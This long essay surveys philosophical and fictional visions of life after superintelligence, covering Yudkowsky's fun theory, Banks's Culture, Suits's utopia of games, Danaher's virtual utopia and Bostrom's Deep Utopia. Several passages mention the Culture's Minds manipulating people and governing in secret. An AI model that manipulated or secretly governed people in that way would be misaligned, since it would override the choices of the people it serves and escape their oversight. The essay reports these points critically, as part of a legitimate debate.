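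Two players recognised the corridor from games they had played. One played *Skyrim*, which lets players change the difficulty at any time, on one of its hardest settings and was tempted to turn it down after every hard battle or the loss of a companion. The other described *Deus Ex: Human Revolution*, in which players can crawl through ventilation shafts around almost every obstacle. He thought the shafts undermined an otherwise well-designed game, even though no one had to use them.

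But the *Skyrim* player also found the hard setting more satisfying overall, so the bypass took away only some of his fun. A bypass is probably more tempting when it is quicker to use. A player who is losing a fight can change the difficulty in seconds, while a climber would have had to book a helicopter a week earlier. Some people may also enjoy refusing a bypass. One reader said he often liked his choices best when most of the alternatives were plainly bad.

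Hiding a bypass means deciding for people what they may have, and a reader asked who anyone would trust to do that. Yudkowsky thought that adults are very rarely justified in taking choices away from other adults who haven't chosen to trust them. He made an exception for parents, who know far more than their children and usually care about them. In the post, he had wondered whether it is kind for a being that sees human flaws from far above to offer people choices they will certainly get wrong. Another reader found it "deeply creepy" to hear this from a man who planned to build an AI that would take over the world.

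### Locks for dangerous powers

Yudkowsky suggested a middle course between offering people everything and forbidding them things. It came out of *The Golden Age*, John C. Wright's novel about a society with helpful superintelligences and one firm law, that nobody may prevent a peaceful act. On the day young Phaethon is to receive an adult's full powers, his father warns him that people are free to harm themselves. A man can delete his own memory or judgment in one rash moment, and his friends can only watch, because nobody may cure him against his will. Phaethon answers that he can't be free to make his own successes without being free to make his own mistakes.

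Yudkowsky thought that a world where people could alter their own brains just by asking would be dangerous, because they would have to resist temptation at every moment for the rest of their lives. He didn't want to forbid such changes, but he wanted people to work out how to make them on their own. Nobody would tell them where the brain's pleasure centres are or sell them a surgical kit, so they would have to study neuroscience and build the kit themselves. The more destructive the act, the less help they would get. For the worst acts, they would have to do the scientific research as well as the engineering, and a superintelligence might forbid standard textbooks in some fields. He hoped that anyone who became clever enough to ruin themselves would also have the sense to avoid it.

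He called such gifts devil's offers, to distinguish them from dangerous choices in general. Gravity keeps people from floating off into space and dying, without giving them a choice, and nobody considers that tyranny. Someone who studies and works hard can still build a spaceship, but the world would be more dangerous if a six-year-old could make one in an hour with string and cardboard.

These locks suit a system of impersonal rules because nobody has to judge whether a particular person is fit to hold a power. They also put years between a bad impulse and the act, which may be their main benefit. But they test for skill and persistence, and someone with plenty of both can still judge badly, as a brilliant neuroscientist in despair might. A lock also stops working once someone who has opened it tells or sells others the method. Yudkowsky placed trade in such powers somewhere between growing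 into them and receiving them from above, but did not take the question further. To ban the trade, a superintelligence would have to police what people tell each other, which is much more intrusive than a physical law like gravity.

The locks extend a wish Yudkowsky set out in *Living By Your Own Strength* on 22 December 2008. He thought modern life feels alien to people partly because they depend on tools they don't understand and couldn't make. He accepted that civilization currently needs specialists. In a richer future, though, people wouldn't have to specialize to stay alive, and could spend their lives acquiring new strengths of their own.

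When LessWrong reran the post, readers doubted its history and psychology. One said that men, women, children and slaves divided up the work in earlier societies too, and that plenty of people enjoy neither reading nor finding things out. Another argued that a team of specialists will solve a crime faster than one person, and asked who would want to make all her own tools when she could buy perfect ones and get on with her life. Speed is no longer a reason to specialize once machines solve the crimes anyway, but the objection about tools still applies. A violinist who had to make her own strings would have less time for the violin, and abundance wouldn't change that unless it also gave her a much longer life.

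### The Culture and its Minds

The best-known science-fiction utopia with superintelligences is the Culture, which Iain M. Banks described in a series of novels beginning with *Consider Phlebas* in 1987. Its citizens neither have nor need money. They have glands that release drugs on command, and they live in perfect health for about four hundred years, after which they usually choose to die. Superintelligences called Minds run their ships and the artificial worlds they live on.

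In *Amputation of Destiny*, Yudkowsky complained that life in the Culture is not very challenging or new, and that a citizen who wants something just asks a Mind. His main objection was that the Minds have taken over as the main characters. He compared them to Aslan, the lion in C. S. Lewis's Narnia stories. Four children arrive in Narnia to fight the White Witch, but Aslan musters the army and defeats her, and the children have little effect on the outcome. Yudkowsky thought the plot would make more sense without Aslan.

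The Minds manipulate people in the novels, but his complaint would apply even if they behaved perfectly. He asked readers whether they wouldn't prefer to have the same health, wealth and freedom with no Minds around. He imagined a reader objecting that this would be impossible, and replied that the reader was then admitting that the Minds were a drawback, accepted for the sake of the benefits.

Banks noticed part of the problem in *Consider Phlebas*, where he wrote that the one desire the Culture couldn't satisfy from within itself was "the urge not to feel useless", and that it justified its pleasant life by helping less advanced civilizations. Yudkowsky found this unstable, because the Culture might run out of people to rescue and the Minds could do the rescuing better and faster anyway. He thought that giving people small parts in the work so that they feel needed wouldn't be enough.

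He wanted either to keep superintelligences from living and competing alongside people, or to create human-level minds with different emotions, who wouldn't feel overshadowed. He also thought the first superintelligence should not be conscious, if possible. An unconscious one could help people without being a new person among them, whereas creating a new kind of conscious mind is a huge, irreversible step. Existing people could then grow at a pace that suited them, perhaps into Minds themselves, and decide later whom else to create.

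Banks defended the Culture in a scene in *Look to Windward*. As one of Yudkowsky's readers remembered it, the composer Ziller asks a Mind whether it could write symphonies as beautiful as his. The Mind could, apparently with ease, but it argues that this doesn't diminish his achievement, and compares composing to climbing a mountain when one could take a helicopter. Another reader noted that people still play competitive chess, although computers beat them. Boucher and McAvan (2026), in *The Digital Tech Broligarchy's Interest in Left-Wing Science Fiction*, quote an essay in which Banks wrote that in the Culture "the only real value is sentimental value". On this view, a symphony can be worth writing because of who wrote it and who cares about it, even if a machine could have written one as good.

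The defence works for composing symphonies and climbing mountains. It works less well for helping other civilizations, the activity that was supposed to stop the citizens from feeling useless, because the people in trouble would presumably want the most competent rescuer available. Banks's characters also attack the Culture. Ziller observes that its people removed almost every natural threat, found their lives hollow, and had to recreate false versions of the terrors their ancestors had fought to overcome. In the essay, Banks himself placed the Culture's humans "somewhere between passengers, pets and parasites".

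Others defended the Minds on practical grounds. One of Yudkowsky's readers thought that people who seek power and glory have always made human societies collapse, and that something like the Minds is needed to stop them. Another said he wasn't going to be the main character anyway, so he didn't see why he should care. That is a fair point, since most people in a world of billions won't be. Yudkowsky would have to reply that people can still matter in a small place, as long as nobody vastly more capable competes with them there.

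Boucher and McAvan are more worried about power. They cite praise for the Culture from people who run AI companies, including Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who called it the best picture of a world after human-level AI, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who called its values a winning strategy. In their view, these readers mistake an ironic and ambivalent work for a blueprint. They argue that the novels make it seem normal for superintelligent systems to govern on everyone's behalf, and that Special Circumstances, the Culture's secret service, makes it seem acceptable to do harm in secret for a good end. They also think Banks preferred the Culture to its enemies, whose own violence eventually defeats them. Their evidence about the novels is stronger than their evidence about the executives, because admiring the novels doesn't mean the executives take their politics from them.

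A design could satisfy these critics without satisfying Yudkowsky, or the reverse. If the Minds answered to elected humans and never deceived anyone, much of Boucher and McAvan's complaint would no longer apply, but the Minds would still outshine everyone they met. An unconscious superintelligence that set the rules of the world and then kept out of sight would leave people as the main characters, but it would hold more power than any government has had, and nobody could vote it out.

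### People who grow faster than others

A reader immediately objected to Yudkowsky that keeping superintelligences away from people doesn't help for long if people can become superintelligent. Among six billion people, somebody will want to grow as fast as possible, and that person will soon make everyone else's efforts unnecessary, just as a Mind would. It seemed morally odd to him to hold her back because her neighbours aren't ready for anyone so clever.

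Yudkowsky answered that someone who grows slowly has a complaint too. If the people around her can gain power at any speed, she may have to grow faster than she would like to keep up. He suggested that a superintelligence could put the people who grow too fast in something like separate societies, or slow down their experience of time.

The second idea presumably requires minds that run on machines. Suppose Ada needs one year of experience to double her abilities and Ben needs ten. If Ada's mind runs at a tenth the speed of Ben's, then after ten calendar years both have doubled their abilities, and neither has pulled ahead. But Ben has lived ten years and Ada only one, so if they are friends, she will miss most of what happens to him.

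One reader objected that everyone would want to run as fast as possible, since a person who skips a thousand years to reach the age of Minds has lost a thousand years of being human, though he allowed that she might get them back at the end. Another expected people to alter themselves in a race to the bottom, and society to split up according to who could still talk to whom. He thought that even with the speeds adjusted, some people would always be the most capable and others would know that they would never catch up. Raising everyone to the same rising standard would avoid this, but then hardly anyone could stand out except by luck. He proposed creating large numbers of new people who care little about status, so that each of the original humans could be as impressive as they liked among them. Yudkowsky had already allowed a similar solution, minds with a different emotional make-up, but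 under this reader's proposal the new people would exist partly to be an audience.

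## Suits and Danaher: a utopia of games

Yudkowsky thought an eternity of difficult games would leave people too little involved in their own lives. Bernard Suits called such a life "the ideal of existence" in *The Grasshopper* (1978), a philosophical dialogue whose hero is the grasshopper from Aesop's fable. In the fable, he plays all summer, stores no food and dies in the winter, while the hard-working ants survive. Suits kept the plot but took the grasshopper's side. He agreed that people have to work in a world with winters, but he thought the point of work was to make work unnecessary, and he asked what people would do if it succeeded.

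### What makes something a game

Suits thought that games have something in common, whereas Ludwig Wittgenstein had used them as his main example of things that share a name but no common feature. *The Elements of Sport* (Suits, 1973) divides game-playing into four parts: a goal, permitted means, rules and an attitude.

In a foot race, the goal is to cross the finish line ahead of the other runners. Suits called this the prelusory goal (from *ludus*, Latin for game), because people can describe it, and even reach it, without playing. A runner who cuts across the infield may cross the line first, but he doesn't win, because winning requires using only permitted means. Similarly, shooting a boxer would be the quickest way to keep him on the floor for a count of ten, but it wouldn't win the match.

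The rules that define a game always forbid the easiest way to the goal. A golfer wants the ball in the hole but may not carry it there. Designers have to judge how much to forbid, because a game that forbids nothing is no longer a game, and one that forbids too much becomes impossible. An example of an impossible game is a race in which runners must stay on the track but the finish line is off it.

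A player needs what Suits called the lusory attitude, which means accepting the rules because they make the activity possible. Being unable to take the easy way isn't enough. In Hurka's half of *Games and the Good*, by Hurka and Tasioulas, a farmer harvests his field by hand because he can't afford a machine. He isn't playing, because he would much rather have the machine. Suits illustrated the attitude with a man named Smith, who wants to get from A to C to hear a concert and is told that he may not go through B, the quickest route. Smith asks whether there are dragons at B, and learns that there is just a rule. He wants to abolish it, but another traveller, Jones, wants to keep it because he is racing Robinson from A to C and avoiding B is part of the race.

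Suits also defined playing a game more briefly as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". This definition suggests an answer to Yudkowsky's worry about the corridor past the enemies. Any golfer could carry the ball to the hole, but few would say that this possibility spoils golf. The rules forbid it, and someone who wants to play golf has no use for it. In Yudkowsky's example, the rules allowed players to use the corridor, so those who avoided it had to enforce a rule of their own. If Suits is right, people might live happily beside a machine that would do anything for them, provided they shared rules against asking it to.

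### From abundance to games

Suits imagined computers that respond to people's thoughts and supply whatever they want, so that yachts and diamonds are as easy to get as breadfruit in Tahiti. Psychologists and social scientists have also learned how to solve every emotional and personal problem. The argument then runs roughly like this:

1. If people can have any result by wishing for it, they don't need to do anything for the sake of its results. Philosophers call this a post-instrumental condition.
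2. People still need something to do. Suits thought that scientists who solve a great problem often feel let down, and compared them to Alexander the Great, with no more worlds to conquer.
3. Anyone who makes an effort is aiming at something, and the computers could supply that thing more easily.
4. So anyone who makes an effort has chosen a harder way over an easier one, for the sake of the activity.
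5. By Suits's definition, that person is playing a game.
6. Games therefore keep enough effort in life to make it worth living, and a life spent playing them is the ideal.

Suits gave two examples. John Striver is bored with leisure and wants to build houses. The computers could produce a house as soon as he thought of one, but he takes up carpentry because it demands more skill. William Seeker wants to do science, although the computers already hold everything that anyone could know. He could ask for the answer but doesn't, much as someone doing a crossword doesn't look up the solution. Both men are doing what people once did for a living, but on Suits's definition they are playing games, as is anyone who mends a kitchen sink when they could have wished it mended.

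Step 4 doesn't hold in every case. Suppose a woman cooks dinner for a friend when the computers could have served a better one. If she just wants him to have dinner, and cooks because she enjoys the challenge, she is playing. But she may want to give him a dinner she made herself, as a sign of affection. The computers can't supply that, so she has no easier way to do it, and the cooking isn't an unnecessary obstacle. Suits could reply that Jones also wants something more complicated than being at C. But Jones wants it for the sake of the race, while she wants it for the sake of her friend.

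Step 6 is doubtful too, because the last activity left need not be the best one. Hurka thinks playing good games is valuable because difficult activities are valuable, but he denies that playing them is the supreme good. Yorke (2019), in *Bernard Suits’ Utopia of Gameplay*, notes that Suits later described his utopia as logically inevitable rather than ideally desirable. That description is hard to reconcile with calling it the ideal of existence.

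The way Suits set up his utopia also removed several rivals to games. Nobody there can come to harm, so nobody needs rescuing, and there is nothing left to discover. He thought art would disappear as well, because it depends on hopes, fears and sorrows that people would no longer have. Archer and Wildman (2019), in *Playing with Art in Suits' Utopia*, replied that playing some games involves engaging with works of art, so utopians who played them would still have art.

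Suits's conclusion is easier to reach because his definition is purely formal. It classifies an activity by its goal, rules and attitude, regardless of what the activity is about, so science falls in the same class as golf. Antunes's recent critique, *Utopia, “Game-Playing,” and Formalism*, examines how both the definition and the utopia rest on this approach. We can use a formal definition to establish that Seeker is playing, but not whether he has lost anything now that nobody needs his results.

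### People who learn that they are playing

Suits raised that worry himself. Early in the book, the Grasshopper describes a recurring dream in which everyone is playing elaborate games while believing they are going about their ordinary affairs. Whenever he convinces someone that they are playing a game, that person ceases to exist.

The dream makes sense only if people can play a game without knowing it. Suits had argued in 1970 that they can, using the example of a businessman called J. B. Lovegold. In Yorke's account, Lovegold realises that he has been keeping a weaker competitor in business because he enjoys competing with him, although it costs him money. He knew what he was doing, but it had never occurred to him that he was playing a game.

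At the end of the book, the Grasshopper has another vision, which Mitchell quotes in *Reconsidering The Grasshopper*. The people of Utopia come to think that if their lives are merely games, those lives are hardly worth living. They persuade themselves that houses built by people are more valuable than houses made by computers, and then they persuade others. Eventually they pass laws against using the computers. Later, everyone comes to see carpentry and science as vital work and games as a way to pass the time between serious tasks.

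Striver and Seeker may still have been playing games, but the vision suggests that people like them couldn't bear to know it, and that they want their effort to be useful as well as absorbing. This makes the utopia a poor ideal for them, since they would abandon it as soon as they understood it.

Until the ban on computers passes, people are deceiving themselves about the value of carpentry. Afterwards, anyone who wants a house has to build one, so their belief has come true. By Suits's definition, a carpenter who works only because he needs somewhere to live is no longer playing. But the need comes from a law that people could repeal, and the work will feel necessary only if they forget this, or at least don't dwell on it. A society that restricted machines to keep its people busy would have the same difficulty.

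Interpreters disagree about how seriously to take Suits's utopia. Mitchell reads it as a comment on the present, which shows that the line between work and play is thin and movable, and that people should ask how they came to value the two so differently. He also lists critics, including Allan Bäck, who dismissed the utopia as "postmodern babble".

Yorke reads the despair as a temporary stage. He thinks people who have just lost their jobs to the machines risk despair and even suicide, as some new retirees do, but that those who survive go on to better games. *Return of the Grasshopper* (2022), a sequel published fifteen years after Suits's death, supports this reading. In it, Suits proposed letting people act out their old jobs as "occupational methadone" until they were ready for something better. Yorke adds that people can also learn to live with boredom, so games and suicide aren't their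 only choices.

The philosopher Deborah Vossen, whose work Research Outreach summarises, thinks Suits leaves people to choose between oblivion and delusion. They can recognise that their efforts are pointless and then vanish, or they can pretend otherwise. She proposes treating life as a game whose goal is "being-in-the-zone", a state of mind in which people contemplate things that are good in themselves. They would then value an activity for helping everyone reach that state. This gives people a purpose they needn't lie to themselves about, but it abandons much of Suits's position. If games are worth playing because they help produce a valuable state, people are again doing things for their results.

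### Can anyone imagine these games?

Suits urged his readers to start inventing "wonderful games" now, in case abundance arrives and leaves them with nothing to do, but he never described one. In his utopia, carpentry and sink-mending are games only because nobody needs the results any more. Yorke concludes that Suits can't have expected these to hold people's interest for ever, and must also have wanted games designed to be worth playing.

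Yorke tries to work out what utopian games would be like, but mostly rules games out. Since nobody can come to harm, boxing seems to be excluded, along with games that depend on lying, such as *Diplomacy*. Boring games would defeat the purpose, which rules out noughts and crosses, because people can solve it, and snakes and ladders, because it gives them nothing to decide. Even chess might be excluded if people had endless hours to study it and computers that knew every best move. That leaves games that mix skill with chance, can't be solved, and have no meaningful stakes.

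Yorke doubts that anyone living today could say more. People now compete for jobs and partners, and many of their games imitate this. Someone raised amid plenty might find such games brutish, and people today might find hers dull. A designer today who tried to entertain her would be like a Neanderthal hoping that Throw-a-Rock would still be popular now. She could not easily design the games herself either, because designing a game to relieve boredom is done for its result, and a strictly post-instrumental world excludes anything done for its result.

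Yorke accepts that Suits may have meant a world where people do very little, not nothing, for the sake of its results, but he thinks life there would still be too foreign for anyone today to understand its games. Unless someone can say what the games are like, there is no good reason to believe that playing them is the best possible life.

John Danaher restated this as an argument from unintelligibility. People can't find a utopia compelling unless they can understand it, and they can't understand Suits's, so it isn't compelling. Danaher agreed that a utopia has to be intelligible, but thought Suits's largely was. Boxing would hardly be immoral if doctors could quickly heal every injury, as they do in *Star Trek*. Bluffing in *Diplomacy* isn't lying, because no player expects the truth. A game that people eventually solve can entertain them until they do, and then they can start another.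 Even if a machine has solved a game, its solution may be far too complicated for a human to use.

Yorke had anticipated some of these replies. He admitted that boxing is harder to exclude if medicine can undo the damage. He also imagined a footballer who asks the computers for a limp to make the game more interesting, or a chess player who asks to forget what she has read. But he wondered whether people who gave up their abilities in this way would be harming themselves.

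Danaher also thought that very rich people already live with something close to abundance, so life without scarcity isn't wholly foreign. But he worried that people might never feel they had enough, because they turn wants into needs. Once they had enough food, they might pursue status just as urgently. That would cure their boredom, but they would be striving because they felt they had to, which Suits hoped to get away from.

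Danaher had always pictured the utopia as people doing for fun much of what they now do from necessity. This makes it easy to understand, but it brings back Suits's fear of boredom. *The intelligibility and adequacy of late-stage utopian games* (2024) offers an answer. It treats Yorke's challenge as a dilemma: familiar games couldn't make an immortal life tolerable, and unfamiliar ones belong to a life too different from ours to aim at. The paper replies that people already play open games, which don't end when somebody reaches a goal, as when two friends try to keep a table-tennis rally going. If the players can also change the rules as they go, they can keep making new challenges for themselves. The philosopher Steffen Borge had objected that utopian games would be intelligible but wouldn't capture people's imagination, and the paper argues that open games could.

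In *The Good Place*, a woman who has played other people's games for thousands of years becomes a designer. If designing games is a game too, Yorke's puzzle about who would design them is easier to solve. But some of her games help people who are trying to become good enough to be let into the Good Place, so the example doesn't show that designing games would hold her interest if nobody needed the games.

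### Danaher's virtual utopia

In *Automation and Utopia* (2019), Danaher used Suits's idea in a larger argument about automation. He thought paid work was bad for most people, and that they should welcome machines that could do it for them. He worried more about machines taking over the rest of life. If computers make discoveries and solve moral and political problems, human effort loses its connection with the good things that happen, and people may become passive.

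Danaher compared two responses to automation. In a cyborg utopia, people join their bodies and brains to technology so that they can keep working on important problems. In a virtual utopia, they leave those problems to machines and put their effort into low-stakes activities, especially games.

Danaher took the cyborg utopia seriously. It would let people go on doing much of what they already value, and it might open new frontiers, such as life in space. But it could also prolong the competition for work, since people would need the latest upgrades to keep up with each other. They would depend on whoever made and controlled the devices inside them. The technology might not come soon enough, and it might change people so much that nobody could tell beforehand whether they would be better off. These problems would be worse if a superintelligence existed. People who wanted to contribute as its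 equals would have to become something close to superintelligences and keep improving as fast as it did.

A village football match is "virtual" in Danaher's sense because nothing very important depends on who wins. He didn't mean that everyone would live inside a computer simulation. Much of what happens in the match is still real, since the players make friends, get better at football, and treat one another well or badly. Danaher took Suits's utopia as one model for such a life. He added Robert Nozick's idea of a framework in which people choose between many communities, so that nobody has to live by one group's idea of a good game.

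Friendships and skills carry over from one game to the next, so a virtual utopia needn't be the string of disconnected episodes that Yudkowsky rejected. It also preserves counterfactual dependence on a small scale, since a village can win or lose a match depending on which way its goalkeeper dives. But her choices no longer affect whether anyone falls ill or goes hungry. Danaher accepts this because machines would deal with those problems better. He argues that games still give people plenty to achieve, because much of an achievement lies in the skill and effort behind it.

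Danaher's utopia therefore needs people who can keep caring about a game while knowing that the stakes are low, which the people in the Grasshopper's vision could not do. Amateur footballers do this every weekend, but most of them also have jobs or families that need them, so we can't learn much from them about how people would feel if football were all they had.

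## Bostrom's Deep Utopia: purpose when effort is not needed

John Danaher expected machines to take over the serious problems and leave people free for games and other things they enjoy. In *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom (2024) asks whether people would still have reasons to do those things. He imagines a solved world, where technology and good government have removed every practical problem and people can reshape human nature as they like. The book is written as a week of lectures by an older version of Bostrom. In the opening lecture, quoted in Kirkus Reviews' *Bostrom Takes a Playful Dive Into Utopia*, he compares this world to a particle accelerator, because extreme conditions can reveal what human values are made of. For example, if someone who runs every morning would stop once a machine kept her just as fit, she probably values fitness rather than running itself.

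### From losing jobs to losing reasons

Bostrom uses the term shallow redundancy for a world where machines do people's jobs better, faster and more cheaply. The writer Calum Chace notes in his review of *Deep Utopia* that a few jobs might remain because customers might want a practitioner who is conscious or has moral status, although conscious machines could then take those jobs too. In *Transcript for Interview with Nick Bostrom* (Bi, 2025), Bostrom gives the examples of priests, prostitutes and politicians.

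Bostrom considers this problem fairly superficial. Peter McCluskey notes in *Deep Utopia* (Bayesian Investor, 2024) that the book mentions two large groups who don't work, children and retired people, and nobody takes their leisure as a sign that society has failed. Bostrom thinks people without jobs would need a leisure culture that teaches them to enjoy things like the arts, nature, sport and conversation. In a review also titled *Deep Utopia* (2024), the philosopher Matthew Hammerton found this part persuasive, partly because of its historical examples of such cultures.

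In a solved world, wanting to consume more would be no reason to get a job, because nobody would pay for human work. So far, that desire has helped keep people working. Almost a century ago, the economist John Maynard Keynes predicted that in a hundred years people would hardly need to work. Bostrom told the interviewer Spencer Greenberg, in Clearer Thinking's *The path to utopia* (2024), that people now work perhaps 25% less and have spent most of their extra productivity on consumption, partly to outdo their neighbours. Greater wealth can't end that competition, since two billionaires can't both own the largest yacht.

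Leisure raises a harder problem, because people do many leisure activities for their results. They shop to get things they like and exercise to stay healthy. In a blog post on the book, Smith gives the example of Bill Gates, who doesn't have to work but still has to brush his teeth and go to the gym. Deep redundancy begins when machines make even this kind of effort unnecessary.

Suppose Greta is an interpreter. Under shallow redundancy, machines interpret better than she does and nobody hires her. She has always wanted to learn Japanese to read Japanese novels, and now she has time. A machine could translate the novels for her, but if she wants to know the language herself, she still has to study it.

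That would change if machines could put the language straight into her brain. As Bostrom described it to Bi, a machine would have to read the current state of her trillions of synapses and work out what they encode. It would then have to find changes that added Japanese without damaging what she already knew or altering her personality too much, and physically make them. He thought this would take a mature superintelligence, and that until one existed, the best way to learn would still be reading, thinking and talking. With such a machine, Greta could go to bed and wake up fluent. She could still spend three years on grammar and vocabulary, but she would no longer need to in order to know Japanese.

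### When people can alter their own minds

Greta might answer that she also studies for the satisfaction of understanding a difficult sentence and the calm that follows an evening's work. Bostrom considers a further power he calls autopotency, the ability to change one's own mental states at will. If Greta had it, she would not need to study for these feelings either, because she could produce them directly.

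Bostrom compared practical needs to an exoskeleton, the hard shell that holds an insect's soft parts together. People have always had to earn the rent and look after their teeth, and these demands have given their lives structure. He wondered whether people without such demands would turn into "contented pleasure blobs".

Autopotency would also let people who despaired at being useless remove that despair. But as Chace explains, Bostrom thinks they could abolish boredom, which is a feeling, without abolishing boringness, which is a property of the activity. The book's example is Peer, a character in Greg Egan's novel *Permutation City*, who has rewired his brain to delight in carving perfect chair legs. He has carved hundreds of thousands of them and is not at all bored, but Chace finds his life profoundly boring and empty of meaning.

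Peer would disagree, but his opinion is weak evidence because he altered himself to hold it. The rest of us didn't choose our tastes on good grounds either. In a passage quoted by steve.blog (2024), Bostrom's leading explanation for people's interest in novelty and varied challenges is that it led their ancestors to gain knowledge and skills. If so, readers' dislike of Peer's life also has an origin unrelated to whether his life is good.

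### Five layers

Bostrom answers the problem in layers, which he calls "five rings of defence", according to The Independent. He begins with pleasure, which he thinks people dismiss too quickly because they picture a drug addict on a dirty mattress. He told Greenberg that pleasure may be intellectually uninteresting but could still be the single most important thing in utopia. Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*, imagines a more attractive version in which a woman walks through a wood at sunrise and feels the joy she felt when her first child was born, together with Einstein's excitement at his first glimpse of relativity. Machines could also give her the sense that this was deeply meaningful. But she hasn't discovered anything, and her feelings don't have to be about anything real.

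Bostrom therefore adds "experience texture", which means that the pleasure comes with rich mental content, such as appreciating beauty or understanding a truth. Machines could improve people's ability to appreciate things as well as supply things to appreciate. Alexander suggests that people could become as discerning as a great critic and then move on to art that no present human could follow. This addresses the complaint that the pleasure is about nothing, but it still leaves people as spectators, and William James was relieved to leave Chautauqua even though he had plenty to appreciate there.

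The next layer is autotelic activity, which is done for its own sake, such as dancing or walking with no destination. A machine can't make such activities redundant by producing their results, because people don't do them for results. People also tire of them slowly. Bostrom thinks a person's 162,330th cup of tea, on her 200th birthday, may be as good as one she drank a century earlier. But drinking tea involves no striving and little risk of failure.

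To restore striving and failure, Bostrom adds artificial purpose, his term for a goal created to give someone something to strive for. Greta could set herself the goal of learning Japanese from books. The project would be difficult and perhaps enjoyable, and it might fail, but she might feel that it was only pretence, since nothing required her to do it.

The last layer, sociocultural entanglement, addresses that feeling. It covers the purposes people have because of their ties to other people, communities and traditions. These purposes can give Greta a reason for effort that she didn't invent herself. They won't make her important in the way a doctor is during an epidemic, and they depend on other people continuing to care what she does.

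### How to make a purpose

An artificial purpose works only if the permitted means are part of the goal. If Greta just wants to know Japanese, a machine that edits her brain can give her the language overnight. But that wouldn't achieve her goal if it was to learn Japanese by studying. Bostrom's example is golf. The rules in Suits's utopia of games work in much the same way, though for Bostrom this device supports only one of the layers.

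The simplest way to acquire such a goal is to adopt it, but Greta can drop it just as easily, perhaps when the grammar gets hard. With autopotency, she could instead alter her mind so that she badly wanted to learn the language by study. The implanted goal would feel like any other ambition and keep her studying, though she would know, unless she erased the memory, that she had implanted it to have something to do.

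People already do something like this slowly and without technology. They start an activity for its results and come to want it for itself, as when someone takes up running to lose weight and later can't imagine giving it up. Bostrom calls such values intrinsified, and steve.blog quotes him describing them as "motivational flywheels". A flywheel keeps turning for a while after the engine stops. On this view, many things people now do for practical reasons might still matter to them after those reasons were gone, at least for the generation that remembered the reasons.

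People could also put the bypass out of their own reach. Bostrom briefly suggests zones without the machines, so that a climber who falls into a crevasse on Everest can't call on them to take him home. Alexander liked these passages best, but he asks what should happen to a climber who changes his mind as he lies dying. If a safe word brings rescue, the climber is not really without help, but if nothing does, the society has agreed to let people die whom it could easily save, to protect the value of other people's climbs. Alexander thinks it's a hard question whether such zones should be legal, and Bostrom doesn't pursue it.

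Other people can also give someone a goal. Suppose Greta wants her friend Paul to have what he wants, and Paul wants her to learn Japanese by studying. She can only give him that by studying. No machine can do it for her, because Paul wants her to be the one who studies. Bostrom thinks this gives Greta a real purpose, even if Paul adopted the wish as a kind of present, so that she would have something that needed doing.

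Bostrom admitted to Greenberg that the bare example is "a bit hokey". Alexander calls it "gimmicky" and shows why with a starker version. One person pledges to be sad unless another climbs Everest, and has her brain altered so that she will be. The climber then has somebody to save, and the person who made the pledge has also done some good by giving the climber a purpose. Alexander thinks a sporting competition that a whole community cares about would be a more natural case.

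The arrangement is fragile as well as odd, because autopotency would let Paul instantly stop wanting Greta to learn Japanese. If he is fond of her and sees that studying makes her miserable, he has a good reason to give up that wish. Greta's purpose therefore depends on Paul keeping a wish he adopted for her sake, even when it makes her unhappy.

### Purposes nobody had to invent

Paul might instead have wanted Greta to learn Japanese for reasons of his own. Perhaps his late wife was Japanese, and he would like his oldest friend to take the trouble to learn his wife's language. In that case, nobody would have invented the wish in order to keep Greta busy. Bostrom calls such purposes natural and thinks some would remain in a solved world.

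They remain when somebody wants a particular person to make the effort. Cooking dinner for a friend as a sign of affection, the case that posed a problem for Suits, is presumably an example, and The Independent reports a similar one, a handmade gift that expresses a particular feeling for someone. Greenberg suggested that if a wedding guest lets an AI write his speech and makes no effort himself, the couple might be disappointed even if the speech is very good. Bostrom agreed and said that such cases are common.

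Honouring the dead is another task that people can't hand over to robots. Alexander gives the example of a hard-working grandmother who wanted her descendants to remember her. A robot could tend her grave perfectly, but it isn't her descendant, so it can't do what she asked. Robots can't keep up certain traditions for people either. Bostrom said that if people built machines to perform their rituals, the tradition would not really have continued. Alexander makes the same point about religion, since nobody can send a robot to fast for them on Yom Kippur.

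Promises are a more mixed case. Suppose a man promises his sister that he will teach her son to swim. If he left the lessons to a robot instructor because it could teach the boy faster, he would break his promise. But if his sister only wanted the boy to be safe in the water, she would probably release him from the promise once a better teacher was available. A promise can remain binding under deep redundancy only if the person it was made to cares who keeps it.

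Parenting is the most important test. Chace reports that in Bostrom's view even parenting could become redundant, because robots could be better parents, and that it couldn't fill enough of a very long life to give it purpose. But Bostrom told Bi that something might still be lost if a robot replaced a parent, even if the robot were so similar that nobody, including the child, ever noticed. The relationship between parent and child would have ended, and the child would be mistaken about who was looking after her. A particular child's parent may therefore still matter even if robots can do much of the work of parenting.

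All of this depends on people continuing to want each other's company. Greenberg mentioned a friend who still preferred to discuss her problems with him rather than with an AI, although she now found the AI more useful than some of her other friends. Bostrom wondered whether his own generation's preference for human company was sound or just a product of its upbringing. If people came to prefer artificial friends, many of the purposes in his last layer would disappear, because fewer people would want a speech or a dinner from anyone in particular.

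Even where such purposes survive, they may seem too small to fill a life. Greta, for example, can honour her grandmother in an afternoon. Bostrom replies by pointing to what he calls quiet values, which he compares to stars hidden by daylight. People now rightly attend to pain, injustice and danger. If those were gone, he thinks it would make sense to care more about subtler things, such as upholding a tradition or giving one's life and relationships a beautiful shape. Lives might become more like works of art, whose significance often depends on who made them and how.

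This idea is attractive, but the comparison is circular. We know the stars are there in the daytime because we have seen them at night. Nobody has lived in a solved world, so we can't yet tell whether people there would notice values that had always been important, or exaggerate the importance of small ones because they had nothing better to care about.

### Interest, fulfilment, purpose and meaning

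Bostrom distinguishes several things that people tend to conflate when they fear an empty utopia. The kind of interest that troubles him is a feature of a life, not a feeling, so Peer's life can lack it even while he enjoys himself. Whether an endless life would run out of interesting things is a separate question. Fulfilment is roughly developing one's potential and accomplishing what one set out to do. He described purpose to Greenberg as something worthwhile that a person has to work towards over time, using various abilities.

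Meaning requires more than purpose. Learning Japanese could give Greta a purpose for three years, but few people would call it the meaning of her life. In the last part of the book, Bostrom discusses a theory of meaning by the South African philosopher Thaddeus Metz. In Hammerton's account, Metz thinks a meaningful life must be directed towards the good in a way that produces value in the world. Chace adds that for Metz such a life should improve overall and include some originality and some help to others. If human effort is redundant, people can't add value to the world, so Bostrom accepts that by Metz's standard life in deep utopia would lack an essential part of meaning.

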